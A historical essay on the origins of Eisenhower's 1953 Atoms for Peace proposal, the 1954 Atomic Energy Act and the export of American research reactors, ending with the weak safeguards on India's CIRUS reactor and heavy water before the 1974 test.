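While on holiday in Denver in August, Eisenhower thought of something hopeful to put in the speech. On 10 September he asked Robert Cutler, who handled national security affairs at the White House, to pass the idea to Strauss and Jackson. Eisenhower suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union each give the United Nations "X Kilograms of fissionable material" for peaceful uses. In his note to the two men, Cutler added that X could be an amount that the United States could spare but the Soviet Union would find hard to match.

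The argument that equal contributions would weaken the Soviet Union more rests on the difference between the two stockpiles. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that the United States had material for 1,000 bombs and the Soviet Union for 200, and each gave up enough for 100. The Americans would lose a tenth of their material and the Soviets half. The American loss would also matter less militarily, because the remaining 900 bombs could destroy every important target, while the Soviet loss might matter a great deal. Nuclear Policy 101's *Atoms for Peace* (2021) explains that American planners had set a "critical date" of mid-1954, when the Soviet Union would have 200 fission bombs, about half of which they expected to reach their targets. Any material that Moscow handed over before then would postpone that date.

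Two days after the speech, Eisenhower wrote in his diary that the United States could give two or three times as much as the Russians and still improve its relative position. But the advantage would last only if Moscow could not quickly replace what it gave away, and the proposal did not limit production. Deciding how much each side should give also required a reasonable estimate of Soviet stocks, which the Americans did not have.

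Strauss raised this second difficulty in a memorandum of 17 September. According to the Eisenhower Foundation's *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities*, he told the president that the idea deserved study but was impractical while Soviet stocks and production remained so uncertain. He had also wondered what good a contribution would do if both countries kept large numbers of weapons, and how anyone would stop an aggressor from seizing the pool. The minutes of the National Security Council (1953) record that its members agreed the same day that any acceptable disarmament system had to include "effective safeguards" to ensure compliance and give warning of cheating. A pool with no inspection of national plants could not provide those safeguards.

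Over breakfasts with Jackson at a Washington club, Strauss came round to the idea and wrote a more ambitious version. He began from the assumption that no known method could enforce an agreement with the Soviet Union. The plan therefore had to benefit the United States even if Moscow cheated, and even if Moscow refused. In his scheme:

- Every country would close its uranium and thorium mines for ten years.
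- The nuclear powers would shut their plutonium reactors, keeping one each to make isotopes for research.
- Each nuclear power would deliver a fixed amount of fissile material every month to a "World Atomic Power Administration".
- The administration would store the material as a very dilute solution in underground tanks, either on a remote island such as Ascension in the South Atlantic or at many scattered sites. A thief would then have to seize a huge volume of liquid and process it before he could make a bomb.

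Strauss had rejected the central idea of the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, international ownership, for anything inside the United States or the Soviet Union. He admitted that his scheme would not immediately reduce the danger of nuclear war, but it would have stopped most new production on both sides if both obeyed. The idea appealed to Eisenhower as a small first step that ordinary people could understand, and by late October Jackson was assembling a speech around it.

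Jackson had already given Eisenhower three conditions for the offer in the White House's *Briefing memo for Saturday's "Candor" breakfast* (1953), dated 2 October. The Russians must be able to accept it if they had "a shred of co-existential reasonableness". If they accepted, the Western position must not suffer seriously. If they refused or stalled, people everywhere must see that Moscow bore the moral blame for the arms race, and possibly for war. Jackson did not yet have the pool in mind, and the draft still ended with a proposal to withdraw Russian and Allied forces from Germany, which he thought too weak. The pool met his conditions better, partly because it required so little of either side.

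### Bermuda and the speech

The ending was still undecided in late November. The Eisenhower Foundation describes a top secret draft of 28 November that has extensive handwritten changes and includes the proposal to put fissile material under an international authority. Eisenhower took the text to Bermuda, where he met the British and French prime ministers in the first week of December.

On 5 December Eisenhower and Strauss met Winston Churchill and his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell. According to Strauss's record, summarised in the Eisenhower Foundation's *Eisenhower and Churchill Discuss Atomic Weapons, Nuclear Cooperation*, Churchill pressed for a return to the close nuclear partnership of the war. The two leaders also discussed what to do if fighting resumed in Korea. Churchill's private secretary, John Colville, noted in his diary that Eisenhower regarded atomic bombs as just the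 latest improvement in weapons, while Churchill thought them something new and terrible. Churchill nevertheless supported the speech. Eisenhower's staff were still revising and copying it on the flight to New York.

Eisenhower (1953) spent the first half of his *Atoms for Peace* speech on what remained of Candor. He told the General Assembly that the United States had carried out 42 test explosions since 1945, that its atomic bombs were now more than 25 times as powerful as the first ones, and that hydrogen weapons reached the equivalent of millions of tons of TNT. He said atomic weapons had "virtually achieved conventional status" in the American armed services, but he gave no figure for the stockpile. He also said that other countries, possibly all of them, would eventually learn what the nuclear powers knew. A government that believed this would have less reason to keep reactor technology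 to itself.

TIME's *Forward Step* quotes Eisenhower's proposal that the governments "principally involved" make "joint contributions from their stockpiles of normal uranium and fissionable materials" to a new international atomic energy agency under the United Nations. The agency would store and guard the material, then allocate it for use in agriculture, medicine and, above all, electricity for what he called the "power-starved areas of the world". He proposed to settle the size and ratio of the contributions in private talks with the Soviet Union and others. He also promised to submit any plan to Congress, which he had to do because the 1946 Act still banned such exports.

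The proposal no longer included Strauss's limits on production. No country would have to close a mine or a reactor, and each could go on making bombs from the material it did not contribute. Eisenhower presented the lack of inspection as an advantage. He said that the first contributions would be small and that countries could begin without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" that went with any attempt at worldwide inspection and control.

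Eisenhower promised that scientists would protect the agency's uranium from surprise seizure, but he did not explain how the agency would check on countries that borrowed it, or mention that reactors running on it might make plutonium. The consultants of 1946 had left small research reactors to individual countries only because an international authority would control the dangerous plants, but Eisenhower offered the reactors in 1953 without that authority.

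Robert Bowie, who headed the State Department's planning staff, asked the right questions three weeks after the speech, though it would have been better to ask them before it. In *Atomic Control Plan*, Bowie (1953) separated the production of fissile material from its storage and its use. He wrote that the pool need not affect production at all, and to that extent would not reduce the danger from known or secret output. He saw little military risk in research or medical uses because the quantities were small. Power reactors worried him more, since they would spread substantial amounts of fissile material around the world. The danger would depend on the design of the reactors and on whether a country had plants to process the material it took out of them.

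### Publicity and the Soviet reply

The State Department treated the speech as a world event. Its *Policy of the United States With Respect to Atomic Energy* includes a circular telegram of 8 December to every diplomatic post except Moscow, and separate messages to and from the Moscow embassy in the two days before. Soon afterwards Jackson wrote to the Operations Coordinating Board, which coordinated such campaigns across the government. The Eisenhower Library holds an outline of 16 December for a broadcast with the journalist Martin Agronsky, and a press chronology of reactions in the Soviet bloc. On 31 December Eisenhower told Jackson to start carrying out his recommendations for the next steps if Strauss and John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, agreed. An Atoms for Peace exhibit at the United Nations later did well enough that Eisenhower favoured making more.

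Almost all American newspapers praised the speech. The Kansas City Star wrote of a "new route of salvation and survival". Most papers described the speech as a move towards disarmament, and many also described it as a blow against the Soviet Union. They paid much less attention to Eisenhower's account of the weapons, which was the part closest to what the Oppenheimer panel had asked for.

The Soviet government gave its considered answer on 21 December. It agreed to private talks but objected that the pool would put a small fraction of the world's fissile material to peaceful use and leave the rest for bombs. It also objected that the plan would neither stop production nor forbid the use of the weapons. Moscow proposed that governments begin instead with a solemn promise not to use them. Gromyko had wanted much the same order in 1946, with the ban first and enforcement later, and an unenforced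 promise would not have required the Soviet Union to give up anything. But the criticism of the pool was sound, and Bowie conceded most of it in a memorandum a week later.

The newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) was cautiously positive in January 1954. It reported that few informed observers thought the pool would guarantee a breakthrough, even if the two governments created it, but that it was at least some movement.

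### What Eisenhower wanted

Historians have read the speech as a sincere attempt at arms control, as propaganda, and as the start of an economic and foreign policy programme. The Eisenhower Library takes the first view, writing that the president felt "a moral imperative to warn" the world about thermonuclear weapons and went to the United Nations because the arms race alarmed him. The library may be inclined to favour Eisenhower, but there is good evidence for its view. He had worried about the hydrogen bomb since his first briefing in November 1952, when he said there was no need to build enough destructive power to destroy everything. He kept working on the speech after his advisers' television plan had collapsed, and the pool was his own idea. His diary entry after the speech would also make little sense if he had been certain that the Russians would refuse.

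Arms control is harder to find in the text. Chernus points out that the administration had decided in the spring of 1953 against any serious disarmament initiative. Cutler told Eisenhower on 19 October that proposals to Moscow were worth making less because Moscow might accept them than because the United States would gain freedom once Moscow had turned them down. He was writing about a wider set of proposals than the pool, but Jackson's third condition and Strauss's insistence on a plan that would be useful even if refused show the same thinking.

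Martin Medhurst, a scholar of rhetoric, relied on such evidence in 1987 to argue that Eisenhower's advisers had designed the speech to win a psychological victory over the Soviet Union. Kenneth Osgood went further in *Total Cold War* (2006), placing the speech in a long propaganda campaign to calm fears of nuclear war, at home and among the allies, while the United States expanded its arsenal. The timing fits Osgood's account, since Eisenhower had approved the New Look at the end of October 1953. This national security policy relied more heavily on nuclear weapons because they were cheaper than large armies.

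Some documents support the stronger claim that officials wanted to make the weapons themselves acceptable. Chernus quotes the minutes of a council meeting in March 1953, during the Korean War, where Eisenhower and John Foster Dulles agreed that the "taboos" around using atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. The committee that wrote NSC 151 wanted the public to understand that an atomic weapon "differs only in degree from other weapons", because this would give the government more freedom of action. The phrase about conventional status in the December speech sounds similar. But both earlier documents predate Eisenhower's idea for the pool. They show that he wanted to weaken the taboo and that Candor's planners meant to help, but neither Jackson nor Strauss gave this as a reason for offering uranium to the United Nations.

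In *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace*, Chernus partly avoids the choice between sincerity and propaganda by treating the speech itself as an act of policy. He argues that Eisenhower's broader aim was "apocalypse management", or keeping the threat of catastrophe under control indefinitely without expecting to remove it. This fits a president who told his staff to find some hope and also wanted Americans to keep paying for the Cold War. But the aim is so broad that almost anything Eisenhower said about nuclear weapons in 1953 could count as evidence for it.

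Drogan (2011), in *Atoms for Peace, US foreign policy and the globalization of nuclear technology*, rejects both older readings. She studied the agreements the United States signed with individual countries up to 1960, and argues that Atoms for Peace was never meant as disarmament and was much more than propaganda. It brought nuclear, economic and foreign policy together, since the same agreement could quiet criticism of American weapons, help a country's development, find customers for American companies and strengthen an alliance. John Krige, a historian of science, also sees several uses in the policy. He adds that scientific exchange let the United States learn what foreign scientists were doing, as the AEC had hoped when it began exporting isotopes in 1947.

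Drogan's account explains the later programme better than it explains the speech. American companies wanted a larger part in nuclear power, and the administration had already promised to seek a new law for them. But Jackson's memorandum of 2 October doesn't mention exports or markets, and Strauss's plan that autumn would have closed the world's uranium mines for ten years, which is hard to reconcile with a hope of selling reactors. Judging by the 1953 documents, Eisenhower most likely wanted an offer that would slow the Soviet build-up slightly if Moscow accepted and embarrass Moscow if it refused. In the speech he also promised electricity to countries outside the arms race, but his officials had not yet worked out how to supply it.

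## The 1954 law and the export of research reactors

Eisenhower could not lend a foreign university any enriched uranium until Congress changed the law. He asked for the change on 17 February 1954, ten weeks after his Atoms for Peace speech, and also asked Congress to let American companies own reactors, which they had wanted for years. He signed the new Act on 30 August. One of its two sponsors, Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, had attacked the AEC in 1949 for sending Norway a millicurie of radioactive iron.

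The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that the 1954 law was the first complete revision of its charter since 1946. Defence was still the paramount objective, but the agency now had clearer instructions to develop peacetime uses of atomic energy.

### What Congress changed

Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, a private company could build, own, sell and export reactors if it had a licence from the AEC. Until the agency found a type of reactor commercially practical, it could license that type only for medicine, research and development. After that, it could grant commercial licences for up to forty years. No company under foreign control could hold one.

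Congress kept all enriched uranium and plutonium in the United States under federal ownership, including any plutonium that formed in a private reactor. The AEC would pay the reactor's owner a fair price for that plutonium. A power company would therefore own its reactor but borrow the uranium. The AEC later used much the same arrangement for research reactors abroad.

The definition of Restricted Data hardly changed and still covered the use of fissile material to produce energy. But Congress now told the AEC to review the category continuously and release what it safely could. From 1955, companies could apply for access permits, which let employees with a security clearance read secret reports on civilian reactors.

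Congress allowed ordinary patents on nuclear inventions, except those useful solely for weapons. For the first five years, the AEC could declare that a patent affected the public interest and make its owner license it to others for a reasonable royalty. This provision responded to the fear that the AEC's existing contractors would use their head start to shut out everyone else.

Section 123 was the important part of the law for other countries. Before the AEC could send a country reactor fuel, or license a company to sell it a reactor, the two governments had to conclude an agreement for cooperation. The partner had to guarantee that it would not use the material for weapons or any other military purpose, or pass it on without permission. The president had to find in writing that the agreement would promote American security and not pose an unreasonable risk to it. The text then went to the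 Joint Committee on Atomic Energy for thirty days while Congress was in session. The 1951 test had been harder to satisfy. It required the president to find that sharing information would not endanger security at all, and it required the commissioners to be unanimous, whereas the 1954 law required only a majority of them.

Senators spent much of July 1954 arguing about whether the government should build nuclear power stations and sell the electricity, an old dispute about public power that had little to do with other countries. The final Act allowed the AEC to sell electricity only from its own research and production plants.

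### Reactors instead of a pool

Eisenhower had offered to put uranium into an international pool, but talks with Moscow made little progress in 1954. According to Jonas's RAND study *The Soviet Union and the Atom* (1958), the United States went ahead alone once it was clear that Soviet delays would hold up the proposed international agency.

The National Security Council set the terms in a policy paper, NSC 5431/1, dated 13 August 1954. The United States would help selected countries build research reactors, train their scientists and supply some uranium, which must not be of "weapons quality". The recipients would pay for the reactors. The speech had proposed a pool of material from the American and Soviet arsenals, whereas the new programme took none from the Soviet Union and let American officials choose who received a reactor.

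Four days earlier, CIA analysts had tried to predict the reaction abroad in a draft titled *Political and Psychological Effects of a US Program for Cooperation* (1954). They expected the United States to gain mainly goodwill, and advised against demanding specific favours in exchange, because Eisenhower had presented his offer as a benefit to mankind. They thought Asian and Latin American governments would enjoy being treated as equals in such an advanced field. They also expected some to complain that they wanted electricity rather than research reactors, and some to ask for money once they learned what a reactor cost to run.

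The analysts also saw that giving one country a reactor could alarm its neighbours. If only one of Argentina and Brazil got a reactor, the other would resent it, and the problem would be worse if American officials could not show that research reactors had no military value. For publicity, the analysts suggested saying that the programme would not advance military uses "except in an indirect and theoretical way", but they did not examine this claim.

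The likely recipients were sorted by scientific ability. Britain, France, West Germany and six other countries were in the top group; India, Japan and Brazil were in the second; and Israel, Spain and Turkey were in the third. Scientific ability was evidently not the main test, because the first agreement went to Turkey. Eisenhower had told the National Security Council in February 1955 that he wanted to hurry the negotiations because the Turks were strong allies and short of power.

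The United States announced in late 1954 that it would set aside 100 kilograms of nuclear material. The Operations Coordinating Board's *Progress Report on Nuclear Energy Projects and Related Information Programs* (1954) describes the material as intended for approved peaceful programmes of the proposed international agency.

### How 20 percent became the limit

Neither the council nor anyone else had defined "weapons quality". Atomic Energy Commission staff worked out a definition later in 1954, in *Research Reactors for Foreign Application*. Modern American research reactors ran on uranium enriched to about 93 percent, which could be used directly in a bomb. Natural uranium could not, but a reactor using it had to be larger and more expensive to supply as many neutrons, so the staff looked for an enrichment level in between.

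Los Alamos advised that uranium enriched to 10 percent was unsuitable for any practical weapon, so the staff proposed to treat it as harmless in any quantity. Los Alamos could not set a definite limit for higher enrichments. The staff thought that between 10 and 20 percent the danger depended on how much a country held, and they proposed a ceiling on that amount that fell as enrichment rose. They admitted that a country at the ceiling might in theory make one small weapon, but only with "the utmost ingenuity".

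They then looked at what the reactors would lose:

| Enrichment of fuel | Uranium-235 needed, compared with 93 percent fuel | AEC staff's view of the weapons risk |
|---|---|---|
| 93 percent | The same | Too high for export |
| 20 percent | 20 to 25 percent more | Acceptable, with a ceiling on quantity |
| 10 percent | Two to three times as much | Negligible in any quantity |

The extra uranium-238 in less enriched fuel absorbs neutrons, so a reactor needs more uranium-235 and must run at higher power to supply the same number of neutrons to experiments. At 20 percent enrichment, this added little to the cost. At 10 percent, the power might have to double or triple, which would require a much more expensive cooling system. The staff recommended 20 percent because reactors became markedly worse below it. No physical boundary exists at 20 percent, and the staff would have preferred 10 percent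 if weapons had been their only concern.

More uranium-238 in the fuel also meant more plutonium. The staff calculated that 20 percent fuel would raise the plutonium output of the AEC's 30-megawatt Materials Testing Reactor from less than 0.02 grams a day to 0.6 grams. Even at that rate, the reactor would have needed about two decades to make enough for a bomb, and most of the reactors on offer were far smaller.

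No American reactor ran on such fuel in 1954. If manufacturers kept to the usual alloy, the fuel plates would have to hold five to ten times the volume of uranium, and this might block the flow of cooling water. The likely solution was a pressed mixture of uranium oxide and aluminium powder, which had passed only limited tests. The AEC expected companies to do the redesign at their own expense. Its staff thought 100 kilograms of uranium-235 would supply three to fifty reactors, depending on the designs.

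The first agreements replaced the sliding ceiling with a flat limit of six kilograms of uranium-235 per country, in uranium enriched to no more than 20 percent, plus an allowance for fuel that was cooling or in transit. By 1957 the AEC was making exceptions for gram quantities used in research and for small amounts for materials-testing reactors, and much larger exports of highly enriched fuel followed. Regulators still use 20 percent as the boundary between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium.

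### From request to delivery

A government that wanted a reactor first made an agreement with the United States. American negotiators saved time by offering nearly every country the same short text. Eisenhower approved Turkey's agreement on 3 May 1955, and it took effect in June. Jonas counts fifteen other countries with which the United States had signed agreements by the middle of July.

The buyer then went to an American manufacturer, since the AEC supplied goods and services only when companies could not. The cheapest choice was a "water boiler", a steel vessel holding a uranium salt dissolved in water. AEC staff estimated that a 300-kilowatt model would cost $300,000 and take a year to build. In a "swimming pool" reactor, plates of uranium fuel hung in an open tank of ordinary water, which slowed the neutrons, carried off the heat and shielded the people standing above. A one-megawatt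 version cost about half a million dollars and took eighteen months to build. A heavy-water research reactor of the same power cost about two million dollars. These prices excluded the reactor building and the fuel, and every type needed at least four to six operators on each shift.

On 11 June 1955, in a speech at Pennsylvania State University, Eisenhower offered to pay half the cost of a research reactor for any friendly country, up to $350,000. That was enough to cover half the cost of a swimming-pool reactor with a modest building. In August 1954, the policy had been to spend no American money on construction. CIA analysts had correctly predicted that recipients would want more help, but they had expected the pressure to come after the reactors were running.

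The Atomic Energy Commission leased the fuel to the buyer. A company turned the uranium into fuel elements, and the buyer normally had to return the used elements to the United States for reprocessing. The buyer therefore never owned the enriched uranium and was not supposed to keep the plutonium.

Training began before there were any reactors to run. The *Special Report on the U.S. Program to Develop Peaceful Uses* (1954) listed a reactor school at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, among the measures the United States would take while it negotiated the international agency. In February 1955 Strauss told the National Security Council that some 300 foreign students were coming for courses that would open in March. The Argonne school opened with 31 foreign students. By February 1957 it had graduated 162 students, 116 of them from 34 foreign countries, with help from two universities.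 At Oak Ridge foreigners could take a shorter course in handling radioactive isotopes, and the class of September 1956 had fifteen Americans and fifteen students from thirteen other countries. The AEC also arranged practical work at Argonne and at Brookhaven, on Long Island, and planned a programme in Spanish at the University of Puerto Rico.

The training was as important as the hardware. If a government misbehaved, the AEC could withhold more fuel and demand the return of what it had leased, but it could not take back what an engineer had learned at Argonne.

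Deliveries were slow. In 1954, AEC staff thought an American-built reactor could be running within a year of an agreement. Twenty months after the Turkish agreement took effect, the United States had still not shipped a sizeable quantity of enriched uranium to any country. Turkey did not have a working reactor until 1962.

### The argument over power reactors

Eisenhower had promised electricity, which research reactors could not supply. In January 1955 the council's planning staff drafted a paper, NSC 5507, that recommended only "continuing study" of building large power reactors abroad. Such a reactor might break down publicly or cost more than forecast, and every country that did not get one would be disappointed.

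At a meeting of the National Security Council (1955) on 10 February, John Foster Dulles complained that the United States had been promising a great boon for over a year and would be in serious trouble if the offer proved "a dud and a bluff". He also dreaded the consequences if the Soviet Union got ahead. Strauss answered that Belgium and other advanced countries would build power reactors with their own money and American advice. He added that the AEC was already supplying libraries of technical reports and had sold heavy water to India. India later used the heavy water in the reactor that made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test.

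Robert Cutler, who ran the council's business, thought it "a cruel deception" to promise cheap nuclear electricity to countries that could not yet use such plants. Eisenhower replied that the local staff could train while the plant was being built. When Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, kept raising the cost, the president told him that coal was selling for $62 a ton in Paris, so there must be places where nuclear power would pay. Cutler had the stronger argument, as the administration's own officials conceded two years later.

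The planners stated plainly in their draft that the United States' capacity to produce uranium-235 gave it a "commanding international position" in nuclear power. Buyers of American reactors would depend on American fuel until someone else offered enriched uranium for sale.

The National Security Council (1955) adopted the revised policy, NSC 5507/2, on 10 March. The Treasury and the Budget Bureau had wanted to forbid gifts of uranium and equipment except in "exceptionally compelling circumstances". Rowland Hughes, the budget director, feared that many foreign governments would ask for handouts. Eisenhower asked him sharply whether he thought corporals would be negotiating with Colombia over its reactor. The final text favored sale or lease but allowed gifts when they served American interests.

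Eisenhower remarked during the meeting that much of the programme was for psychological and political advantage. He wondered why, in that case, they shouldn't put a submarine's reactor into a merchant ship and send it round the world as an advertisement. Strauss thought this could be done in ninety days as a stunt, but preferred to spend two years on a new design. Eisenhower hoped for something before the following month's conference of Asian and African governments in Indonesia. The ship, the *Savannah*, entered service in 1962.

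The approved policy had six objectives. The United States would keep its lead in peaceful atomic energy, especially power, and help friendly countries develop it as fast as possible. It would also strengthen ties among them, forestall Soviet success in the field, secure foreign uranium and prevent the diversion of fissile material to weapons. Only the last objective concerned the spread of the bomb, and the council did not say which objective should take priority if helping countries quickly made diversion harder to prevent.

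### Geneva and the release of reactor information

Dulles had proposed the large scientific conference on atomic energy that the United Nations held in Geneva in August 1955. Strauss had told the council in March that the AEC would build a reactor there for $300,000 to $400,000 and leave it behind if the Swiss agreed. It was a swimming-pool reactor, and visitors could look down through the water at the glowing core. The Swiss government bought it afterwards.

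Soviet scientists brought a report on their first nuclear power station to Geneva. Moscow had announced in the summer of 1954, without giving details, that the station was supplying electricity. No Western country then had a reactor designed to do so. Jonas writes that the station turned out to be a pilot plant of only 5,000 kilowatts, whose electricity probably cost much more than ordinary power. But the design was original and the plant worked.

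At the conference, scientists from both sides presented much that their governments had kept secret. The American papers included a description of the chemistry of reprocessing. A reader would still have had to build a plant and learn to run it, but not to discover which process worked. In April 1957, the *Joint Progress Report (State Department and AEC) on Implementation of NSC 5507/2* called the conference the programme's greatest concrete accomplishment so far and credited the massive American contribution of technical information.

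Secrecy restricted the sale of reactors abroad. The AEC could discuss classified designs only with countries whose security arrangements it had approved, which at first meant Britain, Canada and Belgium. American companies needed special permission even for unclassified work abroad. In October 1955 the AEC replaced this requirement with a general authorisation for all unclassified work, so each further declassification enlarged the export market.

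The largest release of information came after December 1956, when the United States, Britain and Canada revised their joint guide to what should stay secret. The AEC would now declassify everything essential to designing, building and running a civilian power reactor, and aimed to finish reviewing the documents by 1 April 1957. American negotiators could then offer power agreements without first settling how the other government would guard secrets. In 1958 the American and British governments also released their research on controlled fusion, the joining of light nuclei to produce energy, in time for a second Geneva conference that September. Enrichment technology stayed secret, which restricted access to one route to the bomb and helped the United States remain the main supplier of enriched fuel.

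### The programme in 1957

By February 1957 American officials had negotiated 43 agreements, but most of the countries that had signed one had not yet bought anything. Twelve countries had ordered sixteen research reactors from six American manufacturers. West Germany was the largest customer, and Denmark, Japan, Brazil, Greece and Venezuela were among the other buyers. About half of the reactors were swimming-pool reactors.

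Uranium was no longer scarce. Eisenhower had raised the allocation for other countries from 100 kilograms of uranium-235 to 20,000, and the State Department and Atomic Energy Commission estimated that they had promised about 11,200 kilograms. This included 5,000 kilograms for the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose statute the member governments had approved the previous October. Another 4,000 kilograms would be unavailable while factories made it into fuel.

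In November 1956 Eisenhower approved new terms for supplying uranium abroad. The price of uranium-235 in 20 percent fuel fell from $25 a gram to about $16. The roughly three kilograms of uranium-235 in a small swimming-pool reactor now cost about $48,000, much less than the reactor itself. The United States also offered to buy the plutonium formed in the fuel at $12 a gram, and promised to use it only for peaceful purposes. A few years earlier Monsanto had also wanted to sell plutonium to help finance a power station, but it had expected that plutonium to go into American bombs.

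The two agencies acknowledged that many poorer countries had at first seen atomic energy as an immediate way to a richer and healthier life, and had since learned about the cost, the time and the need for trained people. American help there now centred on basic science, isotopes and research laboratories, which was close to what Cutler had argued in 1955. A few countries still hoped for nuclear electricity soon, and the Dominican Republic had arranged for a 10,000-kilowatt power reactor, which it never got. Latin America had no nuclear power station until 1974, when Argentina opened one supplied by West Germany.

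On propaganda, the agencies wrote that the programme had made American weapons policy more acceptable abroad, above all during three years of protest against nuclear tests. They conceded that this effect "cannot be measured" but called it substantial. Their best evidence on opinion was a poll in eleven countries, in which 75 percent of respondents named the United States as the leader in peaceful atomic energy. But the poll, conducted by a nuclear trade publication, covered only 102 people, many of them scientists and industrialists with an interest in the subject. None of the figures in the report concerned attitudes to American weapons. The claim does show that officials regarded the reactors partly as a way to defend American weapons policy. This supports Osgood's reading of Atoms for Peace, though more as a description of the later programme than of the 1953 speech.

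Thomas Murray, the AEC commissioner who had warned in 1953 against fooling the public, attached a dissent. He thought the United States was failing at the first objective of NSC 5507/2, to keep its lead in nuclear power. The AEC was relying on private companies to build power stations, and he predicted that by 1960 the only large supply of nuclear electricity would come from the government-backed plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. He wanted the government to build several large reactors at once. His prediction was nearly right, since the next large American station, Dresden in Illinois, did not begin supplying power until 1960. It is less clear whether this mattered, because Murray assumed that leadership depended on how much nuclear power a country produced. His colleagues replied that Britain needed nuclear power sooner because it was short of fuel, and the United States was working on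 more types of reactor than anyone else.

### British and Soviet competition

Fear of the Soviet Union recurred throughout the council's discussions, but it can't explain how the research programme began. In August 1954, the month the council adopted NSC 5431/1, the CIA's analysts thought it unlikely that Moscow would offer reactors to underdeveloped countries.

The analysts were wrong, partly because of the American programme. Early in 1955 the Soviet government offered research reactors to several of its allies. Jonas attributes this partly to the need to save face with the West, and partly to pressure from Eastern European scientists, whose countries had supplied the Soviet programme with uranium and received almost nothing in return. Even these allies had to pay for their reactors. Outside the bloc, Yugoslavia bought one and Egypt received substantial help, while talks with India failed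 over the Soviet terms. Moscow kept the programme small and slow because it did not want its allies to build bombs.

The United States led in research reactors and the Soviet Union followed. Soviet announcements probably hurried some American decisions, including the grants of June 1955, but the United States would have had a programme anyway.

Britain was a more serious rival in nuclear power. In October 1956 it opened a large station at Calder Hall that produced both electricity and plutonium for weapons, and it later sold power stations to Italy and Japan. In the poll that the agencies cited, 52 percent of respondents named the United States as the leader in civilian nuclear power and 40 percent named Britain. British reactors ran on natural uranium, so buyers did not need American enrichment. In January 1957 the AEC responded by inviting American companies to propose reactors that used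 natural uranium and heavy water, and it had its own contractors work on the same type.

By December 1957 the National Security Council (1957) was divided over how much the government should do to promote American power reactors abroad. In 1958 the United States agreed on a joint power programme with Euratom, the atomic energy community of six Western European countries. Euratom's planners had talked of 15 million kilowatts of nuclear capacity by the end of 1967, which the State Department and the AEC had publicly called feasible. At the end of 1967 the six countries had only a fraction of that capacity.

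American officials worried more about customers who wanted to be independent than about losing sales. In 1957 the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) reported that India, and to a lesser degree Japan, did not want to rely too heavily on the United States. Both appeared to be planning their own sources of nuclear material, free of outside control, and France and West Germany showed a similar interest. The AEC could impose its terms only on countries that needed its uranium.

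## India's CIRUS reactor and the test of 1974

India's first large reactor ran on natural uranium, so the AEC could not control it by leasing or withholding enriched fuel. Canada gave India the reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States sold India the heavy water to run it. On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion using plutonium from CIRUS. In 1986 an article in Foreign Policy still described India as the only country to have made an atomic bomb from imports meant for peaceful use.

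### Two contracts and a secret letter

Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led the Indian nuclear programme, began planning it in 1944, three years before independence, and wanted it to be self-reliant from the start. According to the Indian Department of Atomic Energy's *Powering the Nation* (2005), his engineers designed and built their first reactor, Apsara, in just over a year, starting it in August 1956. But Apsara was a one-megawatt swimming-pool reactor that ran on British enriched fuel, and reactors of this type make hardly any plutonium. Bhabha also wanted a much more powerful reactor.

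In 1955 Canada offered to build India a version of NRX, its heavy-water reactor at Chalk River, that would produce 40 megawatts of heat. The reactor would be aid under the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth development scheme for South and South-East Asia. NonPro Archive's *CIRUS Reactor* (1956) summarises the agreement that the two governments signed on 28 April 1956. Canada paid the external costs of design, manufacture and supervision, while India provided the site, local labour and materials. Canada also promised to train Indian staff and to send experts for the construction and first months of operation. The governments put off deciding who would supply the fuel until the reactor was nearly ready.

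In return, India promised to ensure that the reactor and "any products resulting from its use", which plainly included plutonium, served only peaceful purposes (quoted in Abraham and Ramana).

The heavy water came from the AEC, which in March 1956 contracted to sell India 21 short tons (about 19 tonnes). Some American documents date the contract to March 1960, the year of delivery. Under the main clause, which the State Department (1970) later quoted to its embassy in New Delhi, India could use the water only for "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes" and could not resell it. The clause did not mention plutonium, although American officials later held that it covered any plutonium the reactor made.

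Neither contract provided for inspection, so Canada and the United States had to take India's word for what happened to the plutonium. Neither defined "peaceful" or gave the supplier a right to take anything back if India broke its promise. The AEC only leased enriched uranium to its customers, but it sold the heavy water outright. It used an ordinary sales contract, seven years before the United States and India signed an agreement for cooperation that explicitly banned military use.

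By early 1960 CIRUS was almost finished, and Canada wanted some check on the plutonium. It got very little. The terms were in a letter of 6 February 1960 from the Canadian high commissioner to Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, which both governments kept secret. In April a Canadian diplomat in Washington, Harry Williamson, let an American official read the letter but not keep a copy. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960) gives the terms:

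- Canada would supply up to 100 fuel elements.
- India would keep the records and inspect itself, counting the fuel elements once a year. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but the two sides would then have to write the report together.
- Only plutonium from the Canadian fuel counted. The letter admitted that nobody could tell which plutonium had come from which fuel.
- India could offer Canada an equivalent amount of plutonium at a fair market price. Canada had first option, for peaceful uses, on any plutonium that India did not want to keep.

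The American told Williamson that, in his view, Canada had no safeguards at all. Williamson said off the record that he also disagreed completely with the terms. Lorne Gray, president of the state reactor company, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had negotiated them with Bhabha before the Canadian foreign ministry knew anything about it. Bhabha had even wanted to keep the terms from his own government.

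Three days later Williamson offered a defence. The 1956 agreement had contained no safeguards, he said, so Canada could not add them in a supplementary one. If Canada had held out, the Indians would have finished the reactor themselves and loaded it entirely with Indian fuel. The Canadians feared that the reactor would then fail and that Canada would share the embarrassment.

Canada had lost most of its bargaining power in 1956, when it promised the reactor without asking for inspection. It was also arguing for strong safeguards at the IAEA at the time, and the American official did not see how it could do both. He also worried that if other countries learned they could get natural-uranium reactors without inspection, American manufacturers would press their own government to relax its terms for enriched uranium.

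The United States got better terms for Tarapur, a power station north of Bombay with two American reactors that needed enriched fuel. Sisco's *SRG Meeting on Indian Nuclear Developments* (1972), a State Department briefing paper, describes the 1963 agreement in a legal annex. The table compares that agreement with the arrangements for CIRUS.

| Supplier and date | What India received | Inspection | What the supplier could do |
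|---|---|---|---|
| United States, March 1956 | Heavy water for CIRUS | None | Protest |
| Canada, April 1956 | The CIRUS reactor | None | Protest |
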